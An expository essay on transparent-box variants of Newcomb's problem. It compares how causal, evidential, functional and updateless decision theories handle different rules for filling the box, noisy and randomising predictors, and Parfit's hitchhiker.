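# Newcomb problems with transparent boxes: how they are formalised and which payoffs they should contain

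## Newcomb's problem with opaque and with transparent boxes

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. Before you choose, a predictor with an excellent record guesses your choice and, depending on the guess, either puts a large sum of money in a box or leaves it empty. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick heard it at a party from a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal. Nozick published it in 1969, and according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the *Journal of Philosophy* called the result "Newcombmania". In the transparent version, you can see what the predictor put in the box before you choose. Some people choose differently in this version, and the recommended choice also changes under at least one major theory.

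### The original problem

Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only Box B ("one-box") or take both boxes ("two-box"). The predictor put the million in Box B if it expected you to one-box, and left Box B empty if it expected you to two-box or to decide by some random event such as a coin flip. It did this before you choose, and you know all of this. Nozick repeats the stipulation about random choices in the commentary that Martin Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 *Scientific American* column.

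| | Predictor expected one-boxing (Box B full) | Predictor expected two-boxing (Box B empty) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The dollar figures stand for utility, meaning how much the agent values each outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) state this convention explicitly in *Functional Decision Theory*. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's first presentation. Later writers often let you see into Box A, since you know what it holds anyway. "Transparent" versions of the problem are the ones in which you can see into Box B.

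Nozick set two arguments against each other. One uses dominance: an act dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. In this argument, the states are the columns of the table. If Box B is full, two-boxing gets you $1,001,000 and one-boxing gets you $1,000,000. If Box B is empty, two-boxing gets you $1,000 and one-boxing gets you nothing. Two-boxing gets you $1,000 more in both states, so it dominates one-boxing, and by this argument you should take both boxes.

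The expected-utility argument starts from the predictor's record. Schmidtz and Wright suppose that the predictor is right 90 percent of the time whichever way you choose. One-boxing then has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Two-boxing has 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. So you should take only Box B. The predictor does not have to be anywhere near that good. If it is right with probability p, the two options break even when

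p × 1,000,000 = (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000,

which gives p = 0.5005. Many of the readers who wrote to Gardner's column did this sum and saw no puzzle left over.

In the original essay, Nozick rejected an obvious way to reconcile the arguments, which is to apply dominance only where the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. This rule would exclude Newcomb's problem, since your one-boxing makes a full Box B much more likely. Nozick rejected it because of a different case. A man knows that his father is either S, who died young of an inherited disease, or T, who did not. The gene for the disease also produces a tendency towards scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he reasons that choosing the academic life would make it likely that S is his father, so he picks baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The choice is evidence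 about who the father is but has no influence on it. Nozick concluded that the test should be whether an act affects the state, which it does not in Newcomb's problem.

Nozick was cautious about how much the parallel proves. Whatever makes one case easy and the other hard might also be a reason to decide them differently, so anyone who offers the comparison must also explain the difference in difficulty. Many readers rejected two-boxing anyway. Of the first 148 letters to *Scientific American* that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 two-boxing; most of the others thought the set-up impossible or inconsistent. Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports a 2020 survey in which 39.0 percent chose two boxes and 31.2 percent chose one.

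Nozick was a two-boxer but came to distrust complete confidence in either argument. Schmidtz and Wright explain why by varying the amount in Box A. Someone wholly sure of dominance would take both boxes even if Box A held one dollar, and someone wholly sure of expected utility would leave Box A even if it held nearly a million, but few people feel that sure in both cases.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

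The two arguments grew into two general theories. Write a for an act, s for a state of the world, and u(a, s) for the utility of doing a when s holds. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act with the highest value of

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s),

where P(s | a) is the probability of the state given that the agent chooses the act. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give this formula as the definition of expected value itself, which shows how natural it looks until a case like Newcomb's comes along. If the agent has already observed something, x, the weight becomes P(s | a, x).

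Causal decision theory (CDT) keeps the utilities and changes the weights:

U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(a)) · u(a, s).

Here do(a) stands for an intervention that sets the act to a from outside, lets its effects follow, and leaves everything else as it was. In an older formulation, from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981, first published in 1978), the agent asks what would happen if it performed each act. In their formula, as the blog post *An argument against some causal decision theories* restates it, the weight is the probability of the conditional "if a were done, s would hold". The two formulations agree on Newcomb's problem.

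Suppose Box B is opaque. The EDT calculation is the one Schmidtz and Wright did above, and it favours one-boxing. Under CDT, nothing you do now changes what the predictor did earlier, so the probability that Box B is full is the same, q, under either intervention. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more for every q, as in the dominance argument.

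Some two-boxers do not rely on the causal dominance principle, so refuting it would not refute two-boxing. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells argue that the principle is false and give counterexamples to it. They defend two-boxing by a different principle, which ties rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value.

Two newer theories need the concept of a policy, which is a function that assigns an act to each observation the agent might make. When Box B is opaque, the agent sees the same thing whatever the predictor did, so choosing a policy is equivalent to choosing an act.

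Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out, an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision function everywhere that function is computed or predicted. A good predictor has in effect already run the function, so an FDT agent treats the prediction as depending on its choice and one-boxes.

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent follows the policy that is best according to the probabilities it held before observing anything. Its observations determine which part of the policy it carries out, but give it no reason to switch to a different policy.

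### Making Box B transparent

Nozick came close to the transparent problem in 1974. A physicist had written to *Scientific American* suggesting that Box B might be neither full nor empty until someone opened it, like an unmeasured electron. Nozick replied with a version in which the far side of Box B is transparent and someone else has been looking through it for a week. The onlooker knows what the box contains, but you still do not, so EDT's expected utility calculation for you does not change.

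In Gibbard and Harper's variant, the subject takes the contents of Box B and learns what they are before deciding whether to take the thousand as well. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes the passage and traces the transparent problem to it. Yudkowsky and Soares instead credit Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). Each attribution is partly right, because Gibbard and Harper had the visible contents decades earlier, but Drescher also changed what the predictor predicts. The sentence Greene quotes changes only when the subject learns the contents.

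Drescher's talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009) describes a transparent-box version in which the predictor simulates you seeing a million dollars in Box B. The predictor fills the real Box B if the simulated you leaves Box A behind, and leaves it empty if the simulated you takes both. Drescher specifies what the simulated you sees because a transparent box lets you see the simulation's result as you choose, so the predictor needs some way of deciding which contents to simulate. In the original problem, the opaque box hides that result from you, so the simulation does not have to predict it.

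The term "transparency" can mislead readers of the older literature. Greene notes that Derek Parfit, David Gauthier and John Broome use it in this context to mean that others can predict the agent, not that the agent can see into the boxes.

Once Box B is visible there are two things you might see, and each calls for an act, which makes four policies:

- one-box whatever you see;
- two-box whatever you see;
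- one-box on a full Box B and two-box on an empty one (the conformist);
- two-box on a full Box B and one-box on an empty one (the rebel).

The transparent version matters mainly because it changes what EDT recommends. When Box B is opaque, one-boxing is evidence that it contains the million. When you can see the million, the probability that it is there is 1 whichever act you choose, so an EDT agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. This is the usual verdict, endorsed by Greene and by Yudkowsky and Soares. CDT recommends two-boxing in both versions. The transparent version is a problem for anyone who prefers EDT because its followers leave Newcomb's problem richer, since a good predictor will rarely show an EDT agent a full Box B.

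The forum post *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* considers a solution in which an EDT agent commits to one-boxing ahead of time. To do this, the agent must understand the whole situation and have the chance to bind itself before it learns what the boxes contain. An agent that first hears of the problem while looking at the money meets neither condition.

Most writers think two-boxing is right in the transparent case. Greene reports that Frank Arntzenius called people who one-box in it "insane". Schmidtz and Wright would switch from one box to two as soon as the opaque box became transparent. They think people are tempted to one-box in the original problem because, with a million at stake, it is hard to be certain that your choice has no influence on the opaque box. Seeing the money removes this doubt, and the average winnings of one-boxers are then no longer relevant to you.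 This explains the switch well for people who one-boxed because of this doubt, but it does not apply to those who accept that they have no causal influence and one-box anyway.

Drescher favours one-boxing even when you can see that the box is full. He argues that if you were to take both boxes, the million would not be there, even though it is there and you cannot change that. He admitted to his audience that this conclusion was too counterintuitive to establish in a short talk. An agent following FDT also one-boxes when it sees the full box.

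### Parfit's hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares support that answer with a second story, taken from Parfit. You are dying in the desert, and a driver offers you a lift to the city if you agree to pay her $1,000 from a cash machine there. She cannot enforce the deal once you arrive, but she detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Being left behind would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000. You must decide whether to pay her once you have reached the city.

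CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay, since they are already safe and paying gains them nothing. But an agent that knows it will refuse cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves it in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that paying in the city is exactly equivalent to one-boxing in front of two full boxes. The driver helps if she expects you to hand over $1,000 once you have been rescued, just as the predictor gives the million if it expects you to forgo $1,000 once you see it.

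The numbers bear them out, with one gap. Count being safe in the city with your money as 0. Adding the same constant to every payoff never changes which option has the higher expected utility, so add 1,001,000 throughout:

| Hitchhiker | Payoff | Payoff + 1,001,000 | Same payoff in transparent Newcomb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rescued, pays | −1,000 | 1,000,000 | Box B full, one-boxes |
| Rescued, does not pay | 0 | 1,001,000 | Box B full, two-boxes |
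| Left in the desert | −1,000,000 | 1,000 | Box B empty, two-boxes |
| (no counterpart) | – | – | Box B empty, one-boxes: 0 |

The hitchhiker left in the desert has nothing further to decide, while someone who sees an empty Box B can still take Box A or leave it. The two problems still match in the relevant respects under Drescher's rule, because that choice has no effect on whether the predictor fills Box B. They would no longer match if the rule depended on what you would do on seeing Box B empty.

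Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that some people would pay the driver and still take both boxes because the two stories are framed differently. Newcomb's problem draws attention to the money left in Box A, while the hitchhiker story draws attention to death in the desert. The hitchhiker story also has moral overtones, since refusing to pay betrays someone who saved your life. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust. The moral overtones can also be read another way. A person who cares about keeping a promise loses something by breaking it, and the payoffs of −1,000 and 0 leave that loss out. For such a person the two problems differ, so it is consistent to pay the driver and take both boxes.

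Before anyone can say which theory does better on these problems, they have to settle what the predictor responds to and which payoffs belong in the model. The predictor might respond to the act you will in fact perform, to what you would do on seeing a full box, or to what you would do on seeing an empty one. Each payoff in Newcomb's table is the sum of two amounts: either a million or nothing, depending only on the prediction, and either a thousand or nothing, depending only on the act. The million cancels out of the comparison between acts under CDT but decides it under FDT, so even a seemingly harmless simplification of the payoffs can favour one theory.

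## Rules for filling a box the chooser can see

The rule "the predictor fills Box B if and only if you will one-box" is complete when Box B is opaque, because there is only one choice to predict. When Box B is transparent, your choice can depend on the box's contents, which under the rule depend on your choice. Both conditions can be satisfied in exactly one way for some choosers, in two ways for others, and in no way for the rest.

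The usual remedy is to have the predictor consider what you would do if you saw some particular contents. That gives two more rules to set beside the original one:

- **Full-box rule:** the predictor fills Box B if and only if it predicts that you would one-box on seeing it full.
- **Empty-box rule:** the predictor leaves Box B empty if and only if it predicts that you would two-box on seeing it empty.
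- **Actual-choice rule:** the predictor fills Box B if and only if you will in fact one-box, whatever you see.

Drescher's version and Arbital's online entry *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* both use the full-box rule. The Arbital entry adds that no predictor could follow the actual-choice rule for every possible agent. The table shows what each of the four policies earns if the predictor never makes a mistake.

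| Policy | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule | Actual-choice rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Conformist (one-box if full, two-box if empty) | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Rebel (two-box if full, one-box if empty) | $0 | $1,001,000 | No consistent outcome |

Each entry for the full-box or empty-box rule comes from applying the policy twice, first to the contents the rule mentions, which determines the real contents, and then to the real contents. Under the full-box rule, the rebel would two-box on seeing a full box, so the predictor leaves Box B empty. The rebel sees the empty box, takes only that, and gets nothing. Under the empty-box rule, the rebel would one-box on seeing an empty box, so the predictor fills Box B. The rebel sees the full box and takes both boxes.

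The rules give the same result for anyone who does the same thing whatever the box contains. They give different results only for the conformist and the rebel. The rebel's policy is the worst under the full-box rule and the best under the empty-box rule, where the rebel collects all the money in two full boxes.

### Why the rebel breaks the actual-choice rule

The predictor should fill Box B if the chooser will take only that box, and leave it empty if the chooser will take both. The predictor cannot follow this rule with a rebel, who takes both boxes on seeing the million in Box B and takes only Box B on seeing it empty.

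This is a diagonal argument, of the kind Alan Turing used to show that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. For any supposed predictor, you construct an agent, here the rebel, that looks up the prediction about itself and does the opposite. This is very easy in the transparent problem, because the rebel can see the prediction from what is in the box. More computing power or a better brain scan would not help the predictor. Even if it knows exactly what the rebel would do in front of a full box and in front of an empty one, it cannot fill the box in a way that matches the choice that follows.

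The same point can be put as an equation. For a given policy, let g(c) be the contents that would be right for someone who sees contents c and acts on them: full if the policy one-boxes on c, empty if it two-boxes. The actual-choice rule requires contents that satisfy

c = g(c).

The box has two possible contents, so there are only four possible functions g, one for each policy. If the policy is to always one-box, g(c) is full for every c, so the only solution is a full box. If the policy is to always two-box, the only solution is an empty box. For the conformist, g(c) = c, so both contents are solutions. For the rebel, g swaps full and empty, so there is no solution.

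The full-box rule replaces the equation with c = g(full), and the empty-box rule replaces it with c = g(empty). Because c now appears on only one side, the predictor evaluates g once and every policy gets exactly one outcome. Under the full-box rule, the rebel can still one-box in front of an empty box, but this does not make the prediction wrong, because the prediction was about a full box.

Under the full-box rule, the predictor can be wrong even if the chooser takes both boxes after seeing that Box B is empty. Suppose the predictor leaves Box B empty for a conformist, who then takes both boxes. This is an error, because the conformist would have taken only Box B if the million had been there.

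MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, conclude from the rebel that, in general, an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule (its policy, in a problem with one decision) and not on the decision itself. They show why with a graph in which arrows run from each variable to whatever depends on it. When the box is transparent, the agent sees the prediction before choosing, so an arrow runs from the prediction to the decision. If the prediction also depends on the decision, a second arrow runs back and creates a loop. The standard way to build a joint probability distribution from such a graph is to multiply the probability of each variable given the variables with arrows into it, and this method does not allow loops. Drawing the arrow into the prediction from the policy instead removes the loop. Any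 probabilities for the prediction given the policy are then consistent with any probabilities for the decision given the prediction.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that a rule for filling Box B can fail even if it is purely statistical and doesn't let the choice cause the earlier prediction. Suppose the rule requires only that the box is full in 99 percent of the cases where the agent one-boxes and empty in 99 percent of the cases where it two-boxes. A rebel one-boxes only when the box is empty and two-boxes only when it is full, so both figures are zero and the rule can't be satisfied.

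### Ways to keep the actual-choice rule

One option is to exclude the rebel. MacDermott and colleagues report that the philosopher Christopher Meacham stipulates that agents may not follow such policies. This removes the contradiction, but nothing in the physical set-up prevents a person from being a rebel. The conformist also still has two possible outcomes, so whoever states the problem must specify which one happens.

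Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, consider a less drastic option. They call the conformist a "cooperative responder" and the rebel a "defier". The predictor cannot be wrong about a cooperative responder, so it simply gets to decide what that player wins, and it cannot be right about a defier. Suppose that defiers are rare enough to leave the predictor's overall record intact, and that the predictor fills the box at random for both kinds of player. With a fair coin, the averages are:

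- conformist: ½ × $1,000,000 + ½ × $1,000 = $500,500;
- rebel: ½ × $1,001,000 + ½ × $0 = $500,500.

Always one-boxing still earns $1,000,000, so Viger and colleagues conclude that it is the best strategy here too. The conclusion follows, but it depends largely on the coin. If the predictor instead always resolved the conformist's case in the player's favour, which the actual-choice rule equally allows, the conformist would do as well as someone who always one-boxes.

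A predictor could also check both hypothetical cases and fill Box B only if you would one-box in each. This rule is well defined because it depends only on your policy. Someone who always one-boxes gets the million, the conformist and the committed two-boxer get $1,000 each, and the rebel gets nothing. The rule is stricter than the full-box rule, though the ordinary phrase "the predictor fills the box if you are a one-boxer" could describe either rule.

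### A predictor that makes mistakes

If the predictor is perfect, as assumed so far, then under the full-box rule someone who would take both boxes on seeing the million never sees it. They therefore have to plan for a situation that cannot occur. Arbital avoids this problem by stipulating that the predictor could be wrong.

The simplest noisy version changes the full-box rule in one place. If you would one-box on seeing Box B full, the predictor fills it for certain. If you would two-box, it fills the box anyway with probability e. Always two-boxing then earns, on average,

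e × 1,001,000 + (1 − e) × 1,000 = 1,000 + 1,000,000e.

The rebel averages 1,001,000e, which is never more than this, because the rebel gives up $1,000 whenever the box is empty. The conformist and the committed one-boxer still get $1,000,000. So a policy of one-boxing on a full box is better when

1,000 + 1,000,000e < 1,000,000,

that is, when e is below 0.999.

Even a predictor that wrongly rewards 99 out of every 100 would-be two-boxers is accurate enough to make one-boxing the better policy. This is because the predictor makes errors only with two-boxers. One-boxers are certain of the million, so two-boxers have to be almost certain of it to come out ahead. This comparison is between averages worked out before anyone has looked in the box. A person who already sees the million gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever the error rate e is.

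A predictor that can err in both directions has to be more accurate than this. MacDermott and colleagues use one that is right 99 percent of the time. An agent that always two-boxes expects 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. A conformist, which has committed to one-boxing when the box is full but is free to take the $1,000 when it is empty, expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. An agent that always one-boxes expects $990,000, which is $10 less, so wrongly leaving the box empty breaks the tie between these last two policies.

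With an error rate of d in each direction, the conformist and the committed two-boxer do equally well when

(1 − d) × 1,000,000 + d × 1,000 = 1,000 + 1,000,000d,

which gives d = 999/1,999, or about 0.49975. The predictor has to be slightly better than a coin flip, much as in the opaque problem.

The predictor's record with full boxes is a poor guide to e. Arbital describes a predictor with a couple of dozen games behind it, in which everyone who saw a full Box B one-boxed. Some players who saw an empty box insisted indignantly that they would have left Box A behind if Box B had been full. According to Arbital, they were probably wrong about themselves, given the predictor's accuracy in the cases that could be tested. But suppose that only 1 percent of players would two-box on a full box, and that the predictor tosses a coin for each of them, so that e = 0.5. Out of 1,000 players, 990 one-box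 in front of a full box and about 5 two-box in front of one. The other 5 see an empty box, so the predictions about them can't be checked. The predictor is right in 990 of the 995 cases that can be checked, or more than 99 percent, even though it has no ability to identify a two-boxer.

At e = 0.5, one-boxing on a full box is still the better policy, with an expected payoff of $1,000,000 compared with $501,000 for two-boxing. But the margin is about half what a reader would expect if they took the "99 percent accurate" record as a value for e.

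### Agents who randomise

The table covers agents whose choice is fixed once they see the box, but an agent could also toss a coin. Nozick had the predictor leave Box B empty for anyone who decides by a random event. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sees no good reason for this restriction and compares it to withholding the million from anyone whose deliberations involve logarithms. People often use random strategies in games. Without Nozick's penalty, the rule for filling the box needs another clause to cover agents who choose at random.

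Let r be the probability that you one-box on seeing a full Box B, and suppose that you take both boxes if Box B is empty. Neal mentions the possibility of counting a prediction of one-boxing as correct whenever the probability of one-boxing is at least one half. Carried over to the full-box rule, this means that the predictor fills the box if r ≥ ½. Your average winnings are then

1,000,000 + (1 − r) × 1,000

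for any r from ½ to 1. They are highest at r = ½, where you get $1,000,500. So the best policy is to toss a fair coin in front of the million, which beats committed one-boxing by $500. The threshold rewards people for being only just one-boxers. Nozick's penalty may be arbitrary, but it does close this loophole.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's rule, which Neal also describes, closes it more gently. If the predictor expects you to one-box with probability r, it fills the box with probability r. In the transparent problem with the full-box rule, your average is

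r × [1,000,000 + (1 − r) × 1,000] + (1 − r) × 1,000 = 1,000 + 1,000,000r − 1,000r².

This increases from r = 0 to r = 1, so randomising never does better than always one-boxing. Neal notes that in the original opaque problem, EDT and CDT still disagree under this rule, with EDT recommending r = 1 and CDT recommending r = 0. The rule's drawback is that it makes the predictor less accurate for choosers who randomise. If someone one-boxes half the time, the predictor's guess matches their choice only half the time.

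Could a predictor that randomises rescue the actual-choice rule? Suppose it fills the box with probability q, and we ask only that q equal the overall probability that you one-box. If you one-box with probability a on a full box and b on an empty one, the condition is

q = qa + (1 − q)b, so q = b / (1 − a + b).

For the rebel, a = 0 and b = 1, so q = ½. The rebel now has a well-defined average payoff of $500,500, but the predictor is still wrong about it every time. For the conformist, a = 1 and b = 0, so the formula becomes 0/0 and any q satisfies the matching condition, which leaves the conformist's outcome undetermined, as before.

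Another question is whether the predictor can foresee the coin. MacDermott and colleagues model a randomising agent as one that observes a source of randomness before it decides, so its policy is an ordinary function of two observations, the box and the coin. If the predictor knows how the coin will land, it can apply the full-box rule to that case, and the box's contents then predict the coin. Arbital describes a way to make money from this, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota. You have until the end of the day to choose, and you resolve to one-box if and only if the S&P 500 share index rises. If you then see a full Box B, you buy call options, which pay off when prices go up. An empty box is a reason to bet on a fall, but only if you are confident that you would have made the same resolution in front of a full one and that your own trades do not move the index. The information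 could easily be worth more than the million in Box B.

Even in the opaque problem, you can sometimes infer what is in the box from your own probability of one-boxing. Neal imagines that half of all participants one-box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, and that the predictor can tell the groups apart perfectly. It predicts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second, and is right 80 percent of the time. But if you know that your probability is 0.8, you can infer that the box is full, as if it were transparent. Neal finds the same defect in a story by Viger and colleagues about a philosophy student who takes both boxes on a game show. The predictor asked her only whether she studies philosophy, and she knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so she can infer before choosing that the opaque box is empty.

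### One name for several problems

Writers use the name "transparent Newcomb" for problems with any of these rules, often without noting that the rules differ. MacDermott and colleagues find that Arntzenius and Gauthier use the actual-choice rule, while in Drescher and in Yudkowsky and Soares the predictor predicts the response to one particular observation. An argument about one version can easily fail to apply to the other.

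Whether the problem is coherent depends on the rule for filling the box. Gibbard and Harper used their variant with visible contents to argue that Newcomb's problem merely rewards irrationality. Viger and colleagues reply that the variant contradicts its own description, because no predictor can be 99 percent accurate about a defier. Neal, who, unlike them, recommends two-boxing in ordinary Newcomb problems, also calls these scenarios "not entirely coherent" for the same reason. This objection is correct about the actual-choice rule, but it doesn't apply to Drescher's version, in which a defier's outcome is definite but poor. A two-boxer who wants to keep Gibbard and Harper's argument can restate it with the full-box rule and ask again why anyone would leave $1,000 next to a visible million.

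In Drescher's version, the predictor considers only what you would do in front of a full Box B, so if you see the box empty, you should take the $1,000. The policy to follow is the conformist's, which is to take only Box B when it is full and both boxes when it is empty. Another common confusion is about this empty-box case. A defender of UDT might say that you should take only the empty box and leave the $1,000, because people who would do that find the box full, but in Drescher's version the predictor ignores what you would do in front of an empty box.

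The defender and the reader are each correct about a different problem. Under the empty-box rule, a policy of two-boxing on an empty box earns $1,000, and a policy of one-boxing on it earns at least $1,000,000. Under the full-box rule, what you would do on seeing an empty box has no effect on what the predictor puts there, so leaving Box A costs you $1,000 if you find Box B empty. UDT therefore recommends different responses to an empty box under the two rules, and the reader's objection is no evidence against it. CDT and EDT recommend taking the $1,000 under either rule, since an agent looking at an empty box can no longer affect whether it contains the million. The defender's example separates the theories only if the predictor's decision depends on how you would respond to an empty box, and the example has to say so.

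## What it means to see a full box that depends on your choice

Suppose the predictor follows the full-box rule and never makes a mistake. Anyone who would take both boxes on seeing the million finds Box B empty, so if you are looking at a full Box B, you are going to one-box. Deciding whether you should would normally involve comparing one-boxing with two-boxing, but here you can't see a full Box B and take both boxes, so one of the two cases you would compare is impossible.

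The difficulty shows up in the formulas. Write F for "I see a full Box B" and T for "I take both boxes". EDT evaluates two-boxing with conditional probabilities of the form

P(X | T, F) = P(X, T, F) / P(T, F).

With a perfect predictor, P(T, F) is zero, so the fraction is 0/0, and the usual verdict that an EDT agent takes both boxes doesn't follow from EDT's formula. CDT does a little better because it sets the act by intervention instead of conditioning on it. But CDT still conditions on what the agent has seen, so if the agent is certain that it would two-box, P(F) is zero and CDT's calculation is undefined too.

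In the forum post *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, Chris Leong makes this point about Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver who predicts perfectly never gives a lift to someone who won't pay, so "the non-payer is in town" contradicts the set-up, and you can prove anything from a contradiction. You could prove both that refusing to pay saves the non-payer money and that it loses them money.

In *Reference Post*, Leong describes the Triviality Perspective, which says you should one-box because it is the only thing you can do. Leong thinks this is a very boring claim that teaches us little about decision theory. Applied everywhere, this reasoning also does harm. For example, a student with an exam in a week might reason that the result has been settled since the start of time, and go to the beach instead of studying. Leong answers that only one thing will actually happen, but to evaluate a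 decision you have to compare it with alternatives, including ones that won't happen.

A reader of Leong's posts gave an example where the trivial answer doesn't help. A predictor cooks you dinner, choosing from the dishes it predicts you will eat. On the trivial reading, if a dish you hate is on the table, you will eat it, and there is nothing more to discuss. But someone who would refuse that dish never gets it. So how you would respond to a situation can matter even when it is the reason the situation never comes up.

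### Adding noise

One solution is to let the predictor make rare mistakes. In Leong's version, the driver draws a random number from 1 to 10,000. If it is 1, the driver picks you up whether or not you would pay; otherwise, the driver predicts perfectly. Even if the number is 120, we can easily imagine that it had been 1, in which case a non-payer would be in town.

In the transparent problem, we can use the noisy rule under which the predictor fills Box B for a would-be two-boxer with probability e. Suppose that before looking you give probability t to being such a person. Then P(T, F) = t × e, and the expected value of two-boxing, given that you see a full box, is

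(t × e × 1,001,000) / (t × e) = 1,001,000.

The error rate e cancels when EDT compares the two acts after seeing a full box, so EDT recommends two-boxing however small e is. When e is exactly zero, EDT recommends nothing. The average winnings of a policy are still well defined at zero, and a committed two-boxer's average falls smoothly to $1,000 as e goes to zero. So a nonzero error rate is needed only by someone who compares acts after looking in the box.

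The answer also depends on where you put the noise. Suppose the predictor is perfect but your eyesight is not. A full box always looks full, but an empty one also looks full with some small probability h. The predictor decides whether to fill the box based on what you would do if it looked full. The box is therefore always full for a one-boxer and always empty for a two-boxer, even when it looks full. Given a box that looks full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so EDT now recommends one-boxing.

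If both kinds of error can occur, the probability that the box really is full, given that it looks full and you take both, is

p = e / (e + (1 − e)h).

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000p, where p is the probability that the box is full given that it looks full and you take both. This beats $1,000,000 only if p is above 0.999. If the predictor wrongly fills the box for 1 percent of two-boxers, then h, the probability that an empty box looks full, has to be below about 1 in 99,000. Roughly, an EDT agent takes both boxes only if h is less than a thousandth of the predictor's error rate. The usual verdict for EDT rests on the unstated assumption that the predictor can be wrong but you can't misperceive the box.

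Leong has a different reservation about noise. People may reasonably want to treat a perfect predictor differently from a nearly perfect one, even if the error rate is tiny. For them, solving the noisy problem doesn't solve the original one.

### Relaxing the story

In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, Leong asks what an agent would do given an input that represents an impossible situation, rather than what it would do in the situation itself. In the hitchhiker problem, a paying hitchhiker would observe first the desert, then the town. Leong gives this sequence of observations a label and feeds the label to the non-payer's decision algorithm. The algorithm outputs "don't pay", so the driver leaves the non-payer in the desert. There is no contradiction, because the algorithm received only a label for being in town, and the non-payer was never there.

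A commitment such as "I won't pay if I get to town" then also makes sense when made by someone who will therefore never get to town, because the commitment is a fact about how the person responds to certain observations. Leong later added a note that UDT already does something very similar, since its policies include responses to observations that the agent could never consistently make.

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019), Leong combined this with a second idea, "erasure". If the problem as stated leaves the agent only one option, erasure removes information until there are several. In the transparent problem, this means erasing what the agent is going to decide, and also the fact that it sees a million, because that would reveal the decision. The remaining agents either one-box, see the million and get it, or two-box, see an empty box and get $1,000, so one-boxing does better.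 Leong points out that this changes whose winnings we care about, from the agent looking at a million to the agent at the end of the game, whatever it saw.

Erasing too much also causes problems. Suppose that after one-boxing you can choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and after two-boxing you can choose between nothing and $10 million. If we have forgotten that you like money, we can't say what two-boxing leads to, because some two-boxers choose nothing. Leong solves this by evaluating whole policies, each covering all three decisions. The best policy is to two-box and then take the $10 million, for a total of $10,001,000, compared with $1,002,000 for the best policy that one-boxes.

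Leong was never comfortable with erasure, which asks you to forget what is in front of you, and revised it in *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*. For a two-boxer, three assumptions can't all be true: that you see the million, that it is there only if the predictor expects you to one-box on seeing it, and that the predictor is perfect. Adding noise gives up the perfect predictor, and erasure gives up the assumption that you see the million. Leong proposed weakening that assumption instead, from "you see a full box" to "you see a full box, or the predictor simulates you seeing one". A two-boxer can satisfy this, because the predictor simulates them seeing a full box and then leaves the real one empty.

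Leong concedes that in one sense this is the same as erasing, since we already knew that the predictor was modelling you. The advantage is that the weakened version is easier to defend as still being the same problem. Leong thinks social convention, not mathematics, determines what counts as the same problem.

One commenter didn't see what Leong needed to defend. The commenter argued that the predictor can still simulate a two-boxer, show the simulation a full box and see what happens. The commenter wrote a small Haskell program in which two-boxing is a consistent outcome, and asked which part of it Leong disagreed with. Leong thought the program was beside the point. A program can run correctly without being a correct reading of the story, just as a valid proof can have a false premise. The story usually has you seeing a full box, and doesn't mention a simulation of you seeing one. Leong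 agreed with the commenter's reading and objected only to adopting it without comment. The commenter then decided that they had no disagreement, since Leong was justifying what people already do.

I think both of them were right, and the program makes it easy to see why.

 

Any such program gives the agent "full" as an input and fills the box according to the agent's answer. A two-boxer receives that input only once, from the predictor, and never faces an actual full box. The contradiction disappears because "you see a full box" is now a question the predictor asks, rather than a fact in the story.

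Another commenter objected to Leong's distinction between you and a simulation of you. The commenter argued that there is no sharp line between the two, so decision theory can't have a separate rule for each, any more than it can for dogs and things that aren't quite dogs. Leong accepted that the line might be fuzzy but thought it bad practice to assume from the start that every simulation of you is you. A predictor may need to reproduce only the parts of your mind that make the decision.

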